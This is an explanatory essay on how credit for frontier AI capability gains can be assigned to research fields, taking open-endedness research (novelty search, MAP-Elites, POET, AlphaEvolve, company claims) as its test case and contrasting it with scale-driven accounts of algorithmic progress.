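# Crediting frontier AI capability gains to particular research fields, with open-endedness as the test case

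## What it means to credit a research field with a capability gain

Every advanced AI system combines work from many research fields. A large language model, which learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it, depends on advances in neural network design, numerical optimization, chip engineering and statistics. An agent built on such a model adds methods from search and software engineering. When a new system outperforms the last one, researchers in several fields can each point to an idea from their field that it uses, and they will disagree about how much credit each field deserves. Credit is hardest to assign for frontier systems, the models and agents among the most capable of their time, because a few large developers build most of them and publish only part of how they work.

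Open-endedness is a good test case for this question. Its researchers study systems that keep generating new and meaningful results without a fixed final goal, much as biological evolution keeps producing new species. For most of its history, the field has been a small community at the edge of machine learning. But AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a recognizable descendant of one of the field's ideas. Language models repeatedly rewrite computer programs, and the system keeps the better ones. The borrowing is documented, but how much it contributed is debatable.

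### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that open-endedness research contributed to AlphaEvolve could mean any of four things.

The weakest form of credit is *priority*, which means that the field had the idea first and can be established from publication dates. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) described a way of storing many different good solutions side by side, ten years before AlphaEvolve did something similar. But engineers often reinvent things, so an earlier date alone is no evidence that anybody read the earlier paper.

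*Influence* means that the later builders learned the idea from that field. Evidence about it comes from citations, acknowledgements and the careers of the people involved. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) names Mouret and Clune's algorithm as one of two inspirations for the part of the system that stores programs. This is unusually direct evidence about that component, but weak evidence about the rest of the system.

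*Function* means that the idea improves the system that uses it. Builders sometimes adopt a method out of habit, or because it was the first thing that worked, so a citation does not show whether a simpler method would have done as well. The usual test is an ablation, which removes or replaces one component and measures the change in performance.

A field's *counterfactual contribution* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the field not existed or been smaller. An idea can pass every earlier test and still fail this one, because another group may have been months away from the same idea, or a cruder substitute might have given most of the benefit. A field can also make a counterfactual contribution by training the people who go on to build a system, even if the system contains none of the field's own methods and an ablation would therefore have nothing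 to remove.

Asking whether a capability gain would have happened if a field had never existed is different from asking whether it would have happened if the field had been smaller. Cutting a field's budget by a tenth need not cause a tenth of the loss that erasing the field would. The first few researchers may have supplied the one idea that mattered, with the next hundred adding little, or the idea may have needed the work of those hundred to become usable.

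### Putting numbers on the difference

A field's counterfactual contribution can be measured as the performance that would be missing at a given date without its research, or as how much later a given level of performance would have arrived.

Suppose the best score on an imaginary benchmark, a set of test problems scored from 0 to 100, first reached 70 on 1 January 2026. Suppose also that without some field F, the best score that day would have been 64 and would not have reached 70 until 1 April. The contribution of F is 6 points if measured as *lost performance* and three months if measured as *delay*. Let P(t) be the best score at date t and T(p) the first date on which anyone reaches score p, with a subscript 0 for the world without F. Lost performance is then P(t) − P₀(t), and delay is T₀(p) − T(p).

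The speed of progress determines how long a delay a given loss in performance represents. In the example, the world without F gains 2 points a month, so it takes three months to make up 6 points. At half a point a month, it would take a year. Saturation also affects the two measures differently. Once both worlds score 99, the lost performance is zero, but the world without F still reached 70 three months late. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still seem to disagree about whether F's contribution was large or trivial, because one quotes the benchmark gap and the other quotes the delay.

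Points on one benchmark also do not convert into points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as a common currency. Their *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an improvement. The calculation has four steps:

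1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same compute C and the improvement added.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

If a technique lifts a model's score from 60 to 68, and reaching 68 without it would take five times the compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains above 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed. Many of their estimates are lower bounds because they worked from other people's published results, and each estimate holds only for a given benchmark and family of models. For example, they estimated that InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks.

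The gain can also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C), such that training with the newer method on compute C/f(C) matches the older method on compute C. The paper compares the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest target for prediction quality and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. A claim that an idea made training ten times as efficient is therefore incomplete without a scale and a point of comparison.

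A compute-equivalent gain can be converted into a delay using the growth rate of compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. If growing budgets were the only way to make up for a missing idea worth a factor of g in compute, the delay would be ln g / ln 4.1 years, or about six months for a factor of 2 and fourteen months for a factor of 5. These figures are best read as upper limits, because somebody else might have found the same idea sooner. If somebody else would have found it within four months, the delay is at most four months, however large the factor.

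### The main ideas of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended if the sequence of things it produces is both *novel* and *learnable* to an observer who tries to predict what comes next. The observer's error in predicting the item at time T, after seeing everything up to time t, is ℓ(t, T). The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, some still later T′ has a higher expected error ℓ(t, T′), so surprises never run out. It is learnable if seeing more of the history always lowers the expected error on a given future item.

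A television that shows random static fails the definition, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and nothing new follows. A television that jumps between unrelated channels also fails, because each channel is a surprise but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict it. The definition depends on the observer, and Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the observers who matter most.

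Much of the practical work descends from *novelty search*. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes random changes to them, and lets the candidates closest to the goal reproduce. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dropped the goal from the scoring and rewarded candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty score of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁ … μₖ among past and present behaviours:

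ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends that lead close to the exit. Rewarding closeness to the exit produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs, picking parents at random did so in 4, and novelty search, which rewards new final positions, did so in 39. They had designed the maze to mislead a goal-directed search, so the result shows that such a search can fail this way, but not how often it does. On an easier maze, rewarding closeness and novelty search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

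In pure novelty search, the user cannot tell the algorithm what counts as good. *Quality-diversity algorithms* restore this ability in a restricted form. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes the aim as a collection of solutions that differ as much as possible in behaviour, each as good as possible of its kind. Competition is local, so a candidate has to beat only those that resemble it.

MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Mouret and Clune described, is the simplest to follow. The user picks a measure of performance and a few features of interest, and the features divide the space of solutions into cells. Each cell holds the best solution of that kind so far. Suppose the solutions are robot designs, performance is speed in metres per second, and the features are height (short or tall) and weight (light or heavy), which makes four cells. A very short run might go like this:

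| Step | New robot | Speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random design: short, light | 1.5 | Fills the empty short-light cell |
| 2 | Random design: tall, heavy | 1.0 | Fills the empty tall-heavy cell |
| 3 | Altered copy of the tall-heavy robot: tall, light | 0.6 | Fills the empty tall-light cell |
| 4 | Altered copy of the tall-light robot: short, light | 1.9 | Replaces the 1.5 robot |
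| 5 | Altered copy of the new short-light robot: short, light | 1.7 | Discarded |

The fastest robot at the end, at 1.9, descends from the slowest one. A search that kept only the leaders would have discarded the 0.6 robot at step 3 and lost that route to the 1.9 robot. Researchers call this jump from one cell to another *goal switching*, and they call an intermediate solution that proves useful later a *stepping stone*. The short-heavy cell stays empty, either because no such robot can exist or because the search has not found one yet.

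In these methods, people still choose the problem. With *automatic curricula*, the algorithm chooses it too, by generating training tasks that suit the learner's current ability. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved obstacle courses together with the two-legged walkers that cross them. POET alters existing courses by adding gaps, stumps and rough ground, and keeps those that look solvable after some further training. It trains a walker on each course and periodically tests each walker on the other courses to see whether it does better than the walker trained there. Training from scratch on the hardest courses failed, and so did a curriculum that led directly towards them. Wang and colleagues name novelty search with local competition and MAP-Elites among their sources, which makes POET part of a *research lineage*, a line of work whose later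 results build on its earlier ones.

The most ambitious member of the family is still a proposal. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) described an *AI-generating algorithm* that would learn to produce general AI by itself, whereas the usual approach is for people to invent the parts one by one and then fit them together. The algorithm would need to learn network designs and learning algorithms, and generate its own training environments. Clune, who also worked on POET, thought the environments were the hardest and least studied part. Clune also remarked that in the few projects that had combined roughly six to thirteen separate AI techniques, researchers could not work out what each technique had contributed.

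Researchers still study systems that have no set target. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), agents using models that handle both images and text bred pictures in a shared archive without being told what to make. The agents kept returning to similar images and made smaller conceptual leaps than the humans who had used the original Picbreeder website. Giving the agents varied personalities narrowed the gap, and in some runs their archive approached or matched the human one in variety.

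### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve uses *LLM-guided evolution*, a family of methods in which a language model rewrites stored programs, an evaluator scores them, and the good ones serve as material for further rewriting. The white paper by Novikov and colleagues describes the system as it was in May 2025.

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, which may be very crude, and marks the blocks of code it may change. The user also supplies an evaluation function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. AlphaEvolve can therefore work only on problems that a computer can grade. One example in the white paper is a program that trains an image classifier, whose scores include the classifier's accuracy.

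Each round of the loop starts with the *program database*, which holds earlier programs and their scores. The system draws one parent program to improve and several others as inspiration. The *prompt sampler* combines these into a long prompt with instructions and any background the user wants to add, such as equations or research papers. *Language models* then generate edits, each of which specifies a passage of code to find and its replacement. In the image example, the parent had an accuracy of 0.862, and the suggested edits increased the number of blocks of layers in the network from three to six and changed the optimizer. In 2025 the system used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and supplied many ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was stronger and supplied fewer but better ones.

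AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent, and the *evaluators* run the resulting child program. They can start with easy tests and drop a failing candidate before the slower ones, because a full evaluation may take on the order of 100 hours of computing. Promising children go into the database with their scores, and the next round begins. Many rounds run at the same time. After 15 such rewrites, one search program found an algorithm that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method since 1969.

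The database is the link to open-endedness. If it kept only the highest scorer, the language models would receive near-copies of one program and generate more of them. Novikov and colleagues therefore wanted it to preserve variety, and they say a combination of MAP-Elites and island models inspired its algorithm. Island models are an older evolutionary technique in which separate populations occasionally exchange members. They also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results even when only one measure mattered. They guess that programs that excel in different ways give the language models more varied material, which is close to the reasoning behind quality-diversity.

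The rest of AlphaEvolve has other origins. It builds most directly on FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that evolved a single short function, needed millions of samples from small language models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files, needs thousands of samples, and does better with better models. Because the user fixes the scoring in advance, AlphaEvolve works toward a set goal, which pure open-endedness research tries to do without. Any credit the field earns here is therefore for a tool it developed while pursuing a different aim.

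### Who needs the credit assigned

Research funders have the most formal version of this problem. Under the guidance for REF 2029 (2025), the next round of the exercise in which the UK's funding bodies assess university research, research "underpinned" an effect on the wider world only if the effect would have been absent or significantly smaller without it. Several university departments can claim the same effect, provided each made a distinct and material contribution. This counterfactual test is a sensible way to find out whether money did some good, but it cannot divide the credit, because the departments' claims don't have to add up to 100%.

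A researcher choosing a field needs to know how much one more person would add, and past credit is only a clue to that. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) note in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that an important problem can still offer little to a newcomer if it is already crowded. Clune argued similarly for AI-generating algorithms. He judged the two routes to general AI about equally promising and argued for moving effort to his own because nearly everyone was working on the other.

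People concerned with the risks of AI want the number for a different reason. They think the faster arrival of powerful systems may be harmful, so they tend to estimate delays. In the discussion of Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay defending early work on training models from human feedback, one commenter guessed that general AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* criticizes a common argument for treating such effects as harmless, that capabilities work hardly matters if others would soon have done it anyway.

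For this group, a field's effect on *differential progress* matters as well as its total contribution. Differential progress means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that create the risk. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), a policy of differential progress might involve delaying dangerous technologies while investing in research that reduces the danger. If a field brings a hazardous capability forward by four months and the safeguard against it by six, the safeguard gains two months on the hazard. If the figures were reversed, the safeguard would lose two months, even though the field would still have sped up safety work.

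Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term *capabilities externality* for a gain in general capability that is a side effect of safety work. They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on a safety score and its effect on ordinary performance separately. This takes two sets of experiments for a single method, but for a whole field it requires estimating how safety and capabilities would each have developed without that field. An error in either estimate can reverse the sign of the answer.

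## The view that open-endedness research drives frontier progress

Most people who make large claims for open-endedness research work in the field themselves. They predict that the fastest route to far more capable AI is through algorithms that keep inventing without a fixed goal. Some add that this has already begun, and that recent advances owe much to the field. The prediction is older than the claim about recent advances. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, called the subject a grand challenge that most readers would never have heard of, and suggested that it could be a way to discover intelligence as well as a component of AI.

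### Clune's argument for AI-generating algorithms

Clune's 2019 case for AI-generating algorithms began by criticizing how researchers build AI. Most papers introduce or refine one building block, such as a kind of memory or a way of setting a network's initial weights. Clune listed more than fifty blocks and called the list very partial. Combining them by this "manual" route is hard, because a block that helps in one combination may not help in another. Clune compared the task to the Apollo programme, and noted that scientific culture mostly rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year.

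An AI-generating algorithm would learn the blocks instead. Clune's plan has three pillars: searching for network designs, learning how to learn (meta-learning), and generating training environments. In meta-learning, an outer training process runs over many tasks until it produces a network that is good at learning new ones. Generating environments includes setting the rule for success in each one and presenting them in an order that suits the learner.

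Clune's main evidence was historical. For decades researchers tried to program computer vision by hand. Then they hand-designed only the features, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they trained whole systems on raw images, and these worked better. Clune expected learning to replace hand design in the same way within machine learning itself, and automatic searches had already found networks that set records on two standard image benchmarks. Clune also argued that the approach can work because biological evolution, a simple algorithm, has produced general intelligence once, although it used an amount of computation that Clune called unfathomable. Clune thought the AI-generating route was somewhat more likely to produce general AI first, but was highly uncertain.

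Even if Clune is right, open-endedness would still share the credit, because researchers had worked on the first two pillars for decades and only the third is the field's speciality. Clune also expected the manual route to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term. The rapid improvement of AI since 2019 is therefore compatible with the argument but weak evidence for it.

### Stepping stones nobody was aiming for

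The third pillar raises the question of what an algorithm that makes training environments should try to achieve. Clune thought it unrealistic to favour environments whose learners become more intelligent. He borrowed an example from Stanley and Lehman in which somebody tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria fail equally, so the test can't guide selection until something about as clever as a child exists. A measure that does guide selection can be worse, because it can lead the search into a dead end, as in the maze that Lehman and Stanley built for novelty search.

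Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extended the point from algorithms to achievement in general. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal often look nothing like it, so people who keep only what brings them measurably closer to the goal discard those stepping stones. Early computers relied on vacuum tubes, which came out of work on radio signals, whereas somebody who wanted a personal computer in the 1800s might have tried to build a bigger abacus. Clune adds that microwave ovens came out of radar technology, which a programme to heat food a little faster each year would never have funded.

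Stanley himself came to believe in open-endedness through Picbreeder, the picture-breeding website. According to Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), he picked an image that looked like an alien face and several generations later found that it had become a racing car.

These cases were all found by working backwards from successes, and they leave out inventions that people reached by aiming directly at them. Clune accepts that a specific target can work when the learner is already close to it. The case for open-endedness therefore depends a good deal on how far the next important capability is from present systems. If each frontier model is a short step beyond the last, developers can make a lot of progress by working to raise benchmark scores.

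The second difficulty, which matters more for assigning credit, is that Stanley and Lehman describe a way of discovering things that human researchers used long before anybody studied open-endedness. Recursive, a company that Clune co-founded, describes the science of AI on its home page as the same open-ended process as biological and cultural evolution. If so, the history of AI is evidence that open-ended *processes* work, even if the people in that history had never heard of novelty search. Stanley and Lehman's argument also gives no reason to expect the next stepping stone to come from open-endedness research in particular. If anything, it is a reason to fund many different fields.

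### Why Hughes and colleagues expect scaling to fall short

Hughes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, wrote the most formal version of the forecast. They start from artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning an AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that such a system would have to be open-ended by their definition, with humans as the observers.

Foundation models, such as today's language models, do not meet this definition when they learn from a fixed dataset. An observer who had fully modelled the dataset would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. Humans may not notice, because nobody can remember that much, but Hughes and colleagues think the limits show up in narrower tasks such as planning.

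They accept that a large enough dataset could in principle produce a superhuman system, since any such system will have learned from some finite body of data. But they argue that nobody could efficiently collect that data in advance, because people seldom record how ideas develop and making discoveries depends on reacting to what one has just found.

Hughes and colleagues therefore expected the gains from scaling on passively collected data to level off soon. They proposed combining foundation models, which have learned roughly what people find interesting, with algorithms that keep producing new material. They outlined four overlapping ways to do this: reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), self-improvement using a model's own feedback, automatic task generation, and evolutionary algorithms.

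This list is so broad that the forecast is hard to score. Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning since 2024, so recent progress doesn't show what passive data alone would have achieved. It also doesn't show that open-endedness research caused it, because reinforcement learning is a much larger and older field.

Their examples have the same problem. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that were new to expert players and that they could learn from. But it did this through reinforcement learning and self-play, a technique that Hughes and colleagues trace to 1959. A system can therefore meet the definition of open-endedness without drawing on open-endedness research. The argument is also about what future systems will need, so it can't establish priority, influence, function or a counterfactual contribution for any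 existing system.

### Evolving language models and their tasks together

Evidence about actual language models comes from Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. Their method, AC/DC, does for small language models roughly what POET did for walking robots, by evolving the learners and their tasks side by side. It works as follows:

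1. Start with at least three versions of one base model, fine-tuned for different purposes such as code or mathematics.
2. Make new models by blending the weights of two parents and adding noise.
3. Have a larger language model write new tasks with automatic marking. It makes them harder or easier depending on how many current models pass, and the system drops tasks that are too similar to old ones or that no model can solve.
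4. Record which tasks each model solves. Keep the best model, and favour others whose pattern of successes differs from that of the models that outperform them.
5. After many generations, choose a group of three or eight models that together solve as many of the generated tasks as possible.

Dai and colleagues then tested the groups on standard benchmarks they had not used during the evolution. Their main measure is *coverage*, the share of questions that at least one model in the group answers correctly. They also tested a more practical setting, in which a procedure picks one answer from those the group gives. The table gives the average difference in percentage points between AC/DC and each alternative across four model families.

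| Alternative | Coverage, 3 models | Coverage, 8 models | Single answer, 3 models | Single answer, 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general model, asked as many times as the group has members | +2.45 | +2.04 | +0.99 | +1.05 |
| A larger model, asked once | +2.68 | +10.19 | −3.89 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4o, asked once | −4.52 | +2.99 | −10.82 | −7.17 |

The group of eight beats GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on coverage, but it gets eight attempts at each question and GPT-4o gets one. A user would not know which of the eight answers to trust, and when the system has to give a single answer, it scores well below GPT-4o.

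The top row is the fairest comparison because both sides get the same number of attempts. Even there, most of the average gain in coverage comes from one family, DeepSeek V1. Coverage for its 7-billion-parameter model rose by 9.35 points with three models and 7.04 with eight. In the three Qwen families, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.04 points to a gain of 1.54.

There is better evidence that the field's ideas contribute to the system's performance. Removing quality-diversity selection lowered performance by 2.39 points with three models and 0.88 points with eight. Removing a much simpler part, a filter that discards models that write gibberish, lowered it slightly more. Evolving the tasks along with the models beat using a fixed set of tasks by 3.62 points with eight models. The citations of Clune, Stanley and Lehman also support the claim that the field influenced the method, but all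 of this evidence concerns models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues also say that their method mostly recombines skills the starting models already have. It is still unclear whether a frontier developer would gain anything from it.

### Teams, companies and what they claim

Dai and colleagues work at Sakana AI, a Tokyo company known for evolutionary methods. In a history of its own research, the company lists six lines of work from 2024 to 2026. They include a training method discovered by a language model, an open-source program-evolution system that solved an optimization problem with only 150 samples, and an agent that won a programming contest with 804 human entrants. The company writes that this research "has systematically shifted the industry" towards evolutionary loops.

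The list supports some claims of priority and shows that Sakana AI's own systems work. A shift in the industry would mean that other developers changed course, and the list doesn't name any that did.

Influence on Sakana AI itself is easier to establish. When Sakana AI (2026) announced a new research group in September, it named "Greatness Cannot Be Planned" as a core philosophy of the company. It also told researchers to work only on things that would not happen without them. The company offers this counterfactual standard as advice on choosing projects, not as a finding about its past work. Sakana AI announced only in October that it would train its own language models from scratch, starting with a small one planned for spring 2027, so it is not yet a test of what these ideas can do at the frontier.

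Google DeepMind builds frontier models and has an open-endedness team. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports a talk by the team's leader, Roberta Raileanu, who quoted Stanley and Lehman's claim that "No prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." Raileanu's team has built DiscoBench, which can generate more than 400 million AI research tasks, and early results suggest that training on more varied tasks helps agents with tasks they have not seen. The talk is good evidence that the ideas have reached people inside a frontier developer, but it doesn't show that the ideas improved the models Google sells. Raileanu also said that current research agents improve early on and then stall, while human experts keep going.

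Stanley now leads a nine-person team at Lila Sciences, a company that combines AI with automated laboratories. The team includes Lehman and a former Google DeepMind researcher. According to Lila's profile of the team, researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta and Sakana AI have adopted quality-diversity methods. If the adoption is as wide as Lila says, it would count as influence. The profile also mentions a method that Stanley and Lehman developed with colleagues at OpenAI, in which language models suggest changes to existing programs. That gives the field some claim to priority over later work on LLM-guided evolution. But Thomas Sheppard, a member of the team, sees only incremental or derivative creativity in systems such as AlphaEvolve and thinks transformative work probably needs another breakthrough.

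Recursive, also called Recursive Superintelligence, has made the largest bet on the forecast. The company aims to build AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), it emerged in May 2026 with $650 million in funding, a valuation of $4.65 billion, fewer than 30 employees and no product. Its eight co-founders include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, who co-authored the paper by Hughes and colleagues. Rocktäschel led Google DeepMind's open-endedness and self-improvement teams, according to *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, an interview with Recursive's chief executive Richard Socher. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* noted that the company had not yet published any concrete technical results.

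In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) described a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and combines promising branches. The paper reports records on three benchmarks. On the first, the system found a way to train a small language model to a given quality about 1.3 times as fast as the best public solution. On the second, which measures the time taken to train a small model to a set standard, it cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. On the third, a set of low-level graphics-chip programs, it closed 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated limit.

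These are real gains on narrow tasks. Recursive says the system "harnesses principles of open-ended algorithms", but crediting those principles requires knowing how well the same language models do without them. Recursive also acknowledges that its models may already have learned many published techniques. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 frontier models on a related training race. The researchers are not strongly convinced that methods from such races would scale up or be useful in real model training.

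In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) reports that Clune puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Zitong Yang, who was about to join OpenAI, was more sceptical. Yang told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveyed the research and found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. The studies do not yet establish that such improvement reliably accelerates.

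### From careers and funding to capability gains

People from a small field now lead well-funded laboratories, but this alone does not show that the field caused any of the recent gains. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* comes close to inferring that it did. GV, the investment arm of Google's parent company, co-led the funding round, and it presents the founders' past breakthroughs and shared "intellectual lineage" as reasons to expect success.

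Money that arrived in 2026 can't explain capability gains from before 2026. A $4.65 billion valuation for a company without a product reflects the results investors expect from it.

The founders also come from several fields. Alexey Dosovitskiy helped invent the vision transformer, a network design for images, and Josh Tobin worked at OpenAI. Recursive's list of advances that its team helped to lead includes vision transformers and language processing as well as quality-diversity algorithms. If the company succeeds, there will be a case for crediting each of those fields. The open-endedness researchers among the founders might also have done equally well if they had trained in another field.

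The researchers' careers support the weaker claim that the field could plausibly have influenced frontier developers, since researchers bring their ideas to the companies they join. But Uber employed Stanley, Lehman and Clune and never became a frontier developer. OpenAI did become one and had an open-endedness team led by Stanley, yet Lehman recalls that both companies treated the subject as "an interesting side quest". Lehman was explaining the appeal of a new employer, which is a reason to discount the remark a little, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the field drove OpenAI's progress.

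Other accounts, by contrast, favor the field because their authors gain when it gets the credit. In a press release announcing that Recursive would spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud services, an Amazon vice-president said that Recursive's results had "outpaced years of community-driven optimization" (Amazon, 2026). On the training race, Recursive's margin over the record was under 3%. Clune's praise for Stanley's team appears on the website of the team's employer.

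People can also trace the same system to different ancestors. GV cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, as part of the heritage that Clune shares with Recursive's staff. In Sakana AI's November symposium report (Sakana AI, 2026), chief executive David Ha describes the same system as a version of an older idea of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, built with language models. Schmidhuber had become the company's chief scientific adviser in September. Both descriptions may be accurate, but giving each ancestor full credit would count the system twice.

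Causation may also run mostly the other way, from better frontier models to open-endedness research. Hughes and colleagues thought that open-endedness had long lacked a good way to steer towards things people find interesting, and that foundation models now supplied one. Recursive's system and AC/DC both depend on language models that other researchers built. If better models made an old research programme practical, investors would have become interested in its leading figures at about the time they did, whether or not the programme had contributed to those models.

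## The view that scale and a few general ideas explain most progress

If better language models revived an old research programme, much of the credit belongs to whatever improved the models. On one widely held view, that was mostly computing power, plus a few general methods that could use it. Most research fields, including open-endedness, would then share the small amount of credit left over.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is the best-known statement of this view. It describes a pattern that recurs over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which helps for a while, but a simpler method using far more computation eventually overtakes it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the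 game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning, which uses even less human knowledge, then improved on those methods. Sutton argues that because computation gets exponentially cheaper, methods that can use more of it win within a few years.

Open-endedness researchers can also cite this history in support of their field. Clune used the same story about computer vision to argue for AI-generating algorithms. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and evolution is a kind of search. His essay ends by asking for AI agents "that can discover like we can". But his argument weakens the case for crediting any particular clever mechanism. In MAP-Elites, for example, the user picks the features that define the cells, and hand-picked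 features are the kind of human knowledge that Sutton expects to become a hindrance.

Sutton's essay contains no measurements. Somebody also has to invent the general methods, and we can't determine from the essay's four well-chosen histories how much of the progress came from those inventions and how much from cheaper computation.

### Where the 22,000-fold figure comes from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, tried to separate the two. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its *loss* measures how badly it does so. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation of this form:

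L = A·e^(−at) / N^α + B·e^(−bt) / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the amount of training text and t is the date in years. The other letters are constants. Larger models and more text reduce the loss. The two exponential terms capture any further improvement that comes with a later date, which Ho and colleagues call algorithmic progress.

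By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. An analysis using Shapley values, which average each factor's added value over every order of adding the factors, attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

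Ho and colleagues called the 22,000-fold extrapolation naive, and they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. The equation also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, or show which ideas were responsible.

### Small gains that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the ideas behind the 22,000-fold figure, which they date to 2012–2023. They started with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one component at a time, retuned the size of the training steps, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

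| Newer choice | What it does | Efficiency gain over the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalization | Rescales signals before each block of the network instead of after | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Adapts the size of training steps for each parameter | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the model where each word stands | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | Changes the function applied inside each block | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Simplifies the rescaling of signals | 1.09× |
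| Cosine schedule | Shrinks the training steps over time | under 1.05× |

None of these reaches a factor of two, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, predicts that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times.

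Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the overlap depends on the method of comparison. The four changes together gave 1.33 with fitted curves and 2.7 with individual training runs, and the second figure is much closer to the prediction.

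This makes credit hard to add up. Even if each component's inventors accurately reported their own ablation results, the gains they claimed would multiply to nearly three times the actual gain.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effects of better data, better ways of splitting text into units, or *mixture-of-experts* models, which run only part of the network on each input. Even with generous allowances for all three, they could explain a gain of only about 76-fold for small models, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

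### Two changes that are worth more at scale

They found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. For each type of network, they fitted the curve L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α), where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's compute advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 3.6. They estimate that it had reached 77-fold by the compute levels of 2017.

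The benefit of the later improvements to the Transformer changed little with scale. A version without the four newer components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, so its scaling curve was nearly parallel to the modern Transformer's.

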